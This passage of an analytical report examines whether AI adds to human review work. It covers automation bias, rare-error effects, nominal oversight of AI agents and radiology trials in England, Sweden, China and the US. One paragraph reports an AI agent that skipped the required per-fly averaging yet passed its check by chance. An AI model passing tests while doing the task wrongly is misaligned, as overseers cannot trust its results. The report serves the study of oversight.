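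Organisations can also keep reviewing everything but do it faster. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed capacity. If the bank's flags doubled to 1,000 and it hired nobody, its analysts would have under seven minutes for each flag instead of twelve. When such a shortage persists, review becomes *nominal*, meaning that it exists on paper but is too hurried or too deferential to catch errors. As evidence, Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Gan found that as submissions to a large machine-learning conference grew, the number of reviews per paper held steady but the reviews got shorter.

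Nominal review is hard to detect from inside an organisation because staff can count only the errors they catch. If reviewers catch 80% of 100 errors, they record 80. If the volume then doubles and they catch only 40% of 200 errors, they still record 80, although the number they miss has risen from 20 to 120.

### How readily reviewers defer to AI

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. It could make review a formality even when reviewers have enough time. Several recent experiments have measured it among professionals, and one also varied how much time the professionals had.

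Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI program's estimates in view. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level a sample needs for a common type of DNA test.

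AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, a participant who had been on the right side of 25% followed the program's estimate to the wrong side. In 29 cases, the program moved someone from the wrong side to the right one. The countdown raised the average error in the harmful switches from 19 points to 28, but did not make them more frequent. Participants under time pressure also gave the program's estimate more weight relative to their own.

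Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary variation between two sittings. A countdown also differs from a long queue, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer with a queue can spend longer on a difficult case, leaving less time for the next one.

The effort needed to disagree matters as well as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Corrections often take extra work in real review too, where approving a case may take one click and overruling the software may require a written reason.

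Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also described rationing their attention, much as the reviewer does in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. They checked AI less when they were short of time, when little seemed at stake or when they trusted the system. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one said. Some had decided a task was not worth checking, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, which is harder to defend as a sensible use of scarce time.

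Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but studies disagree about how much. In the best-known experiment, an older one reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

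*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reported a more reassuring result for experts. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. With so few readers, the result may not hold widely. If it does, an overloaded department that brings in junior staff to review AI findings is choosing the people most likely to accept the AI's false alarms. Each false alarm they accept can lead to further tests for someone else to carry out.

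A reviewer who defers to AI may still make better decisions on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays were 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. Students lost 9.6 points after incorrect feedback. On the overall figures, the feedback improves average accuracy unless it is wrong in almost three-quarters of cases. This is less useful to a hospital that relies on readers to stop the program's mistakes, because readers do worse on those cases than they would without the program.

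Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found the bias with experiments that did not. Many of those that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The effect was much weaker when experts did a realistic version of their own job, and four studies found none. The survey covers only a small number of studies, and Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts doing a familiar task. Still, the Scottish breast-screening evaluation offers some support from actual practice, since reviewers there dismissed about 96% of the extra scans that the software flagged.

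### When errors are rare

Reviewers also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. In each comparison, the target appeared in about half of the images in one condition and in 1–30% in the other. In laboratory experiments, rarity alone has raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%.

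In the analysis, the change came almost entirely from people demanding more evidence before saying that a target was present. The evidence they demanded rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not change significantly. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller, since the largest shifts came from small studies and Caruso and colleagues could obtain data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

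This matters for oversight because a person who checks an AI's work is looking for errors, which become rarer as the AI improves. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. A better version makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer now rarely sees one and misses 40%, so 8 get through. The miss rates are invented, but they show how a program could make 80% fewer errors while the number that reach the public falls by only 20%. The reviewer also contributes much less, catching 12 errors instead of 90.

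Feedback can also affect how reviewers respond when targets become rarer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, whether white blood cells in images were of an abnormal type linked to leukaemia. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% during the study. When participants were told after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells grew rarer, though less so than novices. Participants who reviewed over 1,000 blood samples a year also became more reluctant. Without feedback, nobody's willingness to call a cell abnormal changed significantly.

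Most reviewers are not told right away whether each decision was correct, so experiments with constant feedback probably overstate the effect in everyday work. But reviewers who get no feedback may be slow to adjust when AI changes the mix of cases they see. Participants who had become cautious in the feedback round stayed cautious in the next round, even though half of the cells were abnormal again. A radiologist who switches from reading every scan to reading only flagged ones, where disease is more common, might likewise keep dismissing findings at the old rate.

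*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn, but some methods have shifted it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of images with many targets, along with feedback, made people more willing to report a target later. In a mammography task, feedback that exaggerated how much people had missed made them report too many targets. An employer could plant known cases among the real ones to counter the effect, and would also learn how many its reviewers miss. But each planted case takes review time, which an overloaded team lacks.

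### Oversight on paper and in practice

Many laws and policies assume that a human reviewer will catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Green argued that the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for bad systems. Green proposed requiring an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

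In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh examine what it takes to oversee an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. They argue that a reviewer needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, be able to direct it, and step in before a failure does damage. Products tend to provide ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but to neglect the knowledge and visibility a reviewer needs to tell when to use them.

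Their main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

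They caught it because examining the agent's procedure was their job and they had time to do it. Most people who use agents have neither that job nor the time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking that record at an ordinary reading speed would take about half an hour, probably longer than finding the answer by hand.

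Reviewers who lack that time use shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed a particular fault.

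Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. In the same paper, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. This is probably because the second system's doubtful cases matched its actual errors more closely. An organisation that chose between the two on accuracy alone could end up doing a third more review than necessary.

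Reviewers may gradually lose the skill to check AI's work, even when they have enough time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people maintain their judgment by doing the work, so handing it to AI weakens their ability to check it. The article is an opinion piece, and the field evidence is thin. Margondai and colleagues discuss the most prominent study, which tracked experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. The share of these colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine in their clinics. But only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths.

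Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give oversight its own time, training and staff, along with the authority to halt a system, instead of adding it informally to a full workload. Staffing has to include some slack, which is hard to justify in a budget because reviewers at 80% load appear idle one hour in five. A manager who cuts their number until they are busy 95% of the time saves about a sixth of the payroll, but cases wait several times as long, and the reviewers have more reason to approve them without checking them properly.

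## Has AI increased the use of medical imaging?

Radiology is the usual example of AI making experts busier. The popular account rests on three claims that each need their own evidence: AI made scans cheaper to read, doctors ordered more of them as a result, and radiologists are now scarcer than ever.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) reports that in 2025 American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in radiology, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so pay rose by about a tenth in real terms.

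Mousa gives three reasons why AI had not replaced radiologists: the software did worse in hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers were reluctant to let it work alone, and radiologists in a 2012 study spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. None of these reasons involves extra scans. Mousa uses the Jevons paradox to forecast what could happen if AI became good enough to read scans by itself. Mousa also concludes that the paradox has held so far, but the evidence for this comes from an earlier technology.

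### The switch from film to digital

Hospitals used to print scans on film, and staff had to carry each sheet to a radiologist, file it and find it again. From the 1990s, hospitals replaced film with picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store images on a server and display them on any connected screen.

Radiologists generally did more work afterwards, but the gains varied widely. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times* says that radiologists at a London hospital each reported 21% more films per month, up from 337 to 407. Health Imaging's *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement* describes a clear gain at Massachusetts General Hospital and no visible effect at New York University's medical centre. Reading itself may have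 sped up only modestly. In a timing test covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *study finds radiologists work faster when interpreting soft copy ct*, radiologists interpreted a CT scan in 16.2% less time on a screen than on film.

Doctors also ordered more scans. Mousa reports that imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and that patients got more scans per doctor's visit. One explanation is that digital systems cut the wait for results, since a scan is more useful if the report arrives before the doctor has to make a decision. The median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from the emergency department.

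National totals can't isolate the effect of digitisation because other things changed in those years, including the arrival of faster scanners. A comparison of American veterans' hospitals better isolates it. Between 1993 and 1996, when the Baltimore hospital gave up film, its scans per inpatient day rose by 82%. They rose by 38% at a similar hospital in Philadelphia that kept film, and by 11% at veterans' hospitals nationally. Scans per outpatient visit rose by 21% in Baltimore and 1% in Philadelphia.

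English hospitals had more mixed results. In *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, Collin, Reeves and colleagues (2008) compared a hospital trust that went digital in 2001–2002 with three that had not. The share of inpatients who had a CT scan rose by less at the digital trust than at the other three. The share of its outpatient appointments with a CT scan rose tenfold, but only from 0.02% to 0.21%, and the increase was almost as large at one of the other trusts. Repeat CT scans within 48 hours doubled, from 1.2% to 2.4%, while repeat X-rays at the next outpatient appointment became less common relative to the other trusts.

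The London figures fit the definition of a Jevons paradox if digitisation caused the growth in scanning. Between 2002 and 2006, the hospital's monthly examinations rose by 30% and the number of radiologists by 15%, so the hospital used more radiologist time even though each radiologist reported more examinations. Without a comparison hospital, we can't tell how many of the extra examinations doctors would have ordered without digitisation.

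### Waits for reports have lengthened

Doctors in the United States have been waiting longer for imaging reports, whereas they should be getting them sooner if AI were repeating the history of digitisation. The Neiman Institute, a health policy research group, measured the time between a scan and its interpretation for outpatients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. According to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*, that time rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024. The years 2022 to 2024, when AI products were already on the market, account for 92% of the increase. An earlier analysis, which Diagnostic Imaging (2026) covered, found that the wait had grown by 63% for X-rays, 256% for MRI and 318% for CT.

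Longer waits give doctors less reason to order a scan. If scan volumes rose anyway, something other than quick reports must have caused the increase, at least among these patients.

The timing also fits queueing theory, which predicts that waits rise steeply near full load. The number of scans had been growing for years, but turnaround times stayed roughly flat through 2021, then rose by 60% in 2023 and another 27% in 2024 (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The researchers suggest that volumes may have reached a "tipping point". They explain in AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase* that radiologists had partly coped by working more and giving up time for teaching and research, but there was a limit to how much they could do this.

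### Are radiologists reading faster?

A study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* covered over 46 million examinations at about 170 American practice sites. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* summarises the results. Between 2018 and early 2024, examinations rose by about 31% and the number of working radiologists by nearly 24%. The average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day at the start and 49.4 at the end.

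Based on these figures, practices handled the extra scans mostly by adding radiologists. If radiologists did not read scans faster, AI cannot have increased demand for scans by making them cheaper to read.

However, the study's averages are not quite consistent. If 24% more radiologists each worked 5% fewer days, as the study found, at almost the same daily pace, they would have read about 18% more examinations, not 31%. The gap may come from how the study averaged over part-time staff and people who joined or left. If faster reading explained the whole gap, the daily pace would have risen by about 11% in six years, still far less than the growth in scans.

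Although the average stayed steady, workloads also changed very differently from one radiologist to another. The busiest quarter of radiologists went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9 and worked almost 20% more days. The least busy quarter fell from nearly 79 a day to 54. Since that group had started with the heavier load, the study seems to have sorted radiologists by their later workload or by how much it changed. Either way, many radiologists can truthfully report that their work has grown by about a third.

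A more serious objection is that an examination in 2024 may take longer to read than one in 2018. AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?* describes a shift toward CT and MRI among inpatients at a Boston hospital between 2012 and 2023. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, total examinations per admission fell from 1.68 to 1.35, mostly because doctors ordered fewer X-rays and ultrasounds. CT and MRI scans per admission rose by about 20%. The hospital's CT workload, measured in units that reflect the effort each examination takes, rose by 81%. If the same shift happened across the country, and the average examination would now take 10% longer to read at the 2018 pace, then a radiologist who still reads 49 a day in the same hours has become about 10% faster.

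*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency* (2026) tested whether AI made reading faster by timing how long 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals took to draft 185,044 CT reports. Both hospitals had introduced software that finds small growths in the lungs. The study compared how drafting times changed for chest scans, where the software could help, and for scans of other parts of the body, where it could not. At one hospital, AI saved 1.4 minutes per report on average, and 2.7 minutes by the second year. At the other, drafting took 0.9 minutes longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

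The overall slowdown of 0.86 minutes for the hospitals combined is probably misleading, because the mix of reports changed. The hospital where AI saved time had always taken longer on chest reports, and its share of them rose from 21% before the software arrived to 75% afterwards. The separate results for each hospital are more trustworthy, and suggest that AI can speed up reading but does not do so everywhere.

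Other studies also disagree about whether AI saves time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a review in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27%, and a hospital study that found reporting was no faster nine months after AI was introduced.

Even at the higher figure, the time AI saves would explain little of the growth in scans. About 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York. If AI cut their reading time by 27% on every scan, the average reading time for all American radiologists would fall by 8%. If reading makes up a fifth of the full cost of a scan, that cost would fall by 1.6%. With an elasticity of 2, which is high, doctors would order about 3% more scans, compared with the 31% increase in the American study. The one-fifth share and the elasticity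 are assumptions, but no plausible values would raise the estimate to 31%.

The saving from faster reading might not reach the doctors who order scans. American insurers generally pay a set fee per examination, which does not fall when a radiologist finishes sooner, and the ordering doctor doesn't pay the radiologist. Faster reading would therefore affect ordering mainly by shortening waits, but waits have grown longer.

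Some radiologists think AI slows them down. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and is optimistic about AI, told Issue Number One that it adds work because every output needs checking: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." This would increase review work even if the number of scans stayed the same.

### Why else would doctors order more scans?

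The ageing of the population is the most obvious alternative explanation, but it is too slow to account for most of the growth. Older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and large numbers of Americans born after the Second World War are now over 65. Yet in projections by the Neiman Institute, which ACR's *An Ongoing Partnership* summarises, imaging grows by only between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT over about three decades, to 2055. Even the figure for CT is less than 1% a year, while examinations at the American practices grew by almost 5% a year for six years.

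If the projections are a fair guide, population growth and ageing account for only a small part of the recent rise. The practices in the study may have taken patients from others, in which case national growth was slower. Otherwise, doctors must be ordering more scans per patient. They were already doing so before modern AI. The 60% rise in scans per insured patient between 2000 and 2008 was about 6% a year, faster than the growth at these practices since 2018.

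*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these scans do patients little good. It puts the share of unnecessary imaging at 20–50% and blames it mainly on doctors' discomfort with uncertainty. Fear of lawsuits also contributes. In one study of injured patients, doctors ordered 38% of CT scans to protect themselves, and only 2.2% of the patients who had such scans received different care as a result. Patients also ask for scans for reassurance, and unexpected findings lead to further scans. A busy emergency doctor may find it quicker to order a scan than to examine the patient fully.

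Defensive ordering can explain growth in imaging only if doctors do it more than before. If they ordered a third of their scans defensively in both 2018 and 2024, the habit would not have increased the total. Waite and colleagues think the threshold for ordering has fallen. They cite a Dutch hospital where CT use rose between 2005 and 2019 while the possible diagnoses that doctors wrote on their requests became less accurate, and they suggest that weaker diagnostic skills lead to more scans. But easy access to scans may also have made doctors less careful about working out a diagnosis first, which would be a kind of rebound effect.

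The shortage of radiologists has causes besides demand. The share who leave the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. The Neiman Institute expects the shortage to stay about the same if nobody acts, because the number of radiologists should grow about as fast as imaging.

### Faster scanning can overload the readers

AI can also increase imaging without helping radiologists read scans. An MRI scanner builds a picture from many measurements taken one after another. AI image reconstruction produces a usable picture from fewer measurements, so each scan takes less time and the hospital can fit more patients into a day. Better scheduling also makes room for more patients by filling gaps between appointments. Both raise *N*, the number of cases, without changing *t*, the radiologist's time per case.

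Staff at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan built a digital platform with an algorithm that schedules scans and another system that distributes the reporting work. The platform does not read images. *Hospital's digital intelligence platform cuts imaging wait times, but with a caveat*, in Radiology Business, reports that examinations rose by 66.4% while the number of staff stayed the same. The time from a doctor's order to the scan fell by 51% for CT and 35% for MRI, but the time from the scan to the radiologist's report rose by 130% for CT and 222% for MRI.

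Only emergency patients got their reports sooner, by 22% for CT and 27% for MRI. The hospital put them first, which lengthened the queue for everyone else. The researchers attribute the slower routine reports to the extra volume without extra staff. Their study compares the hospital before and after the change, so it can't rule out that demand for scans was already rising, but two-thirds more work would almost certainly have affected the radiology department's queue.

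Another Chinese hospital avoided this. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a platform that, among other changes, used AI to decide which scans radiologists should read first. Examinations rose by 57.7%, yet the average time from scan to report fell from 48.6 hours to 28.1. Reordering a queue cannot by itself shorten the average wait unless quick cases go first, so the hospital must also have gained reading capacity or used its existing capacity better.

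### Blood clots in the lung

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis studied one type of scan in a large American hospital system from 2012 to 2024. When doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, they order a CT scan in which a dye makes the blood vessels show up white. A radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps in the vessels. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites in the system introduced software that looks for the same gaps. If it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an alert.

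The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The number of scans rose from about 7,300 a year before the software arrived to at least 12,000 a year afterwards, an increase of some 65%. The totals for the two periods, 54,150 and 62,915, differ by only 16% because the first period was much longer. But the growth began long before AI. Monthly scans tripled from 300 to 900 between 2013 and 2020, and the first sites switched the software on only in the second half of 2019. Covid-19, which can cause blood clots, arrived about half a year later.

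If AI had encouraged doctors to scan patients who were less likely to have a clot, radiologists should have found clots in a smaller share of the patients scanned. That share hardly changed, at 10.1% before AI was introduced and 10.3% after. More sensitive reading of the scans could have hidden a small decline in the share of patients who had clots, but a large increase in scanning because of AI would probably have caused a noticeable drop.

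Radiologists read an average of 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI may have improved productivity, but note that staffing changes could also explain the increase. Staffing deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Ten scans a month is a tiny part of a radiologist's work; the average in the American productivity study was 49 examinations a day. The hospital system could have produced the increase by assigning these scans to fewer people, and 187 radiologists signed reports in the AI period, compared with 309 before it.

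The paper also describes the speed of diagnosis as stable, at 3.6 hours before the software and 3.7 after. These times start at the doctor's order, so they include the waits for the scanner and for a radiologist. Radiologists typically took about 15 minutes to finalize a draft report, so even a large change in reading speed would barely affect the total. The alerts also did little to bring urgent cases forward. The typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of flagged scans when the alert arrived, and the time to diagnose patients with a clot rose by 23 minutes.

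Radiologists did change how they responded to the flags. They rejected 30% of the clots that the software reported in the first year, but only 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have fallen into automation bias. When the software found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

The averages again hide a lot of variation. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Female radiologists rejected 11.6% and male radiologists 18.0%. Radiologists who looked at the software's highlighted image for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of flags, while those who looked much less or much more often accepted 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that those who rarely look are ignoring the software, while those who often look examine its evidence closely enough to find mistakes. A hospital that tracked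 only agreement rates could not distinguish these two groups.

The share of patients who had more than one scan fell from 27% to 18%. The paper suggests this could mean that AI reduced doctors' uncertainty, but a simpler explanation is that patients in the shorter AI period had less time to come back. Over a fixed 30 days, repeat scans rose from 3.6% of all scans to 5.3%. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients to 5.1%, which is more than chance would readily explain, although the paper calls mortality roughly unchanged. The pandemic could account for the rise, as could the growth in the share of scans from emergency departments from 56% to 75%.

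These results all compare the years before AI with the years after it, so they cannot show what AI caused. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate AI's effect next, using differences in when sites adopted the software and the more or less random assignment of patients to radiologists. The Beijing study has a stronger design, but it measured how long reports took rather than how many scans doctors ordered. The Wuhan study measured the number of scans, but its platform did not read them.

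The staggered rollout could also help to show whether AI has increased imaging use. The three largest sites had the software by September 2019, while another large site got it only in July 2022. If AI leads doctors to order more scans, orders should have grown faster at the first three sites than at the later one between those dates, relative to each site's earlier trend.

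## Do AI findings create more follow-up work for doctors?

An abnormal scan usually leads to follow-up work. A suspicious chest X-ray, for example, leads to a CT scan, which may lead to a specialist appointment, a biopsy and an operation. AI could therefore give doctors more to do if it flagged more abnormalities, even if it saved radiologists time on the first image and the number of first images stayed the same. The best evidence comes from two large randomised trials, one of chest X-rays in England and one of mammograms in Sweden. Smaller studies have counted the scans and referrals that followed AI flags.

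### Chest X-rays in England

Under national guidance in England, patients whose chest X-ray suggests lung cancer should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. Hospitals often miss this target. In April 2025, patients whose GP had ordered a chest X-ray typically waited two days for the report, and the typical wait for a chest CT was 15 days.

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI could speed this up by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested from five NHS hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. The software examined every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. The researchers randomised only the prioritisation, switching it on or off for a whole day at a time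 at each site.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan (all scans) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (scans within 14 days) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but none of the later differences was statistically significant. The median time to a CT, 53 days, is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes scans done for unrelated reasons, sometimes months later.

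Woznitza and colleagues think the reports did not arrive early enough to change what happened next. The timings support this view, since starting every later step 13 hours sooner would have brought patients' diagnosis forward by only about half a day, out of more than six weeks.

They add that the hospitals may have lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the tests and appointments that follow. This is an inference, since the trial did not measure how many CT slots or clinic appointments were free. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, a radiographer (someone who takes X-rays and may also be trained to report on them) read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, even though the health service was under similar strain. That trial was much smaller, with 49 cancers,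 and a hospital may be able to find same-day scans for a few patients but not for many. Still, it suggests that hospitals can speed up the later steps by reorganising them. LungIMPACT changed only the order in which people read the X-rays, and just 172 CT scans took place on the same day, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without.

Prioritisation may have slightly increased the number of early scans. On days when it was on, 3.4% of patients had a CT within 14 days, compared with 3.0% on other days. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the researchers had randomised individual patients, but they randomised days, which makes chance differences more likely. Early scans were also not one of the trial's planned outcomes. The share of patients who had a CT at any time was almost the same, at 15.6% and 15.1%, so prioritisation may have brought some scans forward without adding many.

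LungIMPACT can't show whether having AI at all led the hospitals to order more CT scans, because the software ran on both kinds of day.

### When AI and the report disagree

The software checked for 29 kinds of abnormality, from nodules to an enlarged heart. Its results differed from the final report on at least one abnormality in 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of those X-rays. They left out the other 1,756 because the difference concerned a common, less serious finding and they had already reviewed a set number of that kind.

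In the paper's breakdown, the experts recommended some action for 4,994 of the 26,505 X-rays they reviewed, or 18.8%, and found nothing to act on in the other 21,511. The abstract gives a higher figure of 6,750, or 23.9%, which appears to be a mistake. That figure seems to include the 1,756 X-rays the experts did not review, because subtracting 21,511 from all 28,261 disagreements gives exactly 6,750.

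Most of those 4,994 cases needed fairly minor follow-up. The reviewers referred 3,077 to the patient's GP for a finding unrelated to the original question. They recommended a CT for 1,231 because of suspected lung cancer or a nodule, and other hospital care for the remaining 686.

AI did not add all of this work. In some cases, the report included a problem that the software had missed. In others, the software and the report disagreed about the heart but both identified the tumour, so the patient would have had a CT anyway. The lung cancer cases give a better idea of what the software contributed. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 450 had an X-ray that both the software and the report classed as abnormal. The software alone classed 53 as abnormal, the report alone 22, and neither did so for 33.

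The 53 patients whom only the software flagged waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the software and the reporter called the X-ray abnormal. A second look at these flags might have helped some of the 53, but it is unclear how many. The software may have flagged something other than the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases where the reporter definitely made an error.

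Finding those patients would mean checking many false alarms. The software marked a nodule on 7,089 of the X-rays with a disagreement, and the reviewers confirmed the nodule on 1,306 of them (18%).

The expert review was part of the trial, and hospitals do not normally do it. In routine use, the person writing the report sees the software's marks and ignores those that look wrong. People who write these reports told the researchers they could dismiss most false positives quickly. A hospital that made the expert review routine would need experts to recheck more than a quarter of its chest X-rays. At two minutes each, the 26,505 reviews in the trial would have taken about 880 hours.

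### Mammograms in Sweden

AI had a much clearer effect on workload in the Swedish trial, MASAI. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national breast screening programme to standard reading or AI-supported reading. In standard reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. The workload and recall figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

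| | Standard reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Meetings to discuss difficult cases | 1,958 | 2,023 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1,110 (2.1%) |
| Cancers detected at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False positives among recalls | 765 | 772 |

Readings fell by 44.2% (44.3% in the interim results from the first 80,000 women) because AI replaced a second expert reading on most mammograms. The programme invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 to 24 months whatever the reading costs, so the savings could not bring in more women, and the number of cases in the earlier equation was fixed.

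Lång, Josefsson and colleagues did not time the radiologists. Their interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, assumes that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, so the 48,444 readings that the AI group avoided would have taken about 970 hours. The AI group also had 83 more recalls. Each would have to take a radiologist almost 12 hours to cancel out that saving, so using AI almost certainly saved radiologists time overall.

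Other doctors probably had more to do, because the 76 additional women with cancer needed pathologists, surgeons and oncologists. The trial did not count these doctors' hours. Lång and colleagues note that whether AI-supported screening is good value for money depends on the cost of this later work.

Some of this treatment may have happened earlier than it otherwise would have. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results, which include cancers that doctors diagnosed within about two years of a clear mammogram. The reported rates correspond to roughly 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards.

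That leaves about 65 more known cancers in the AI group. Many of them would probably have been found later, at another screening or when they caused symptoms. Finding those cancers earlier meant doing the work sooner, and may have made treatment simpler, because most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest-grade type, which is the most likely to be harmless. The next screening rounds should help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

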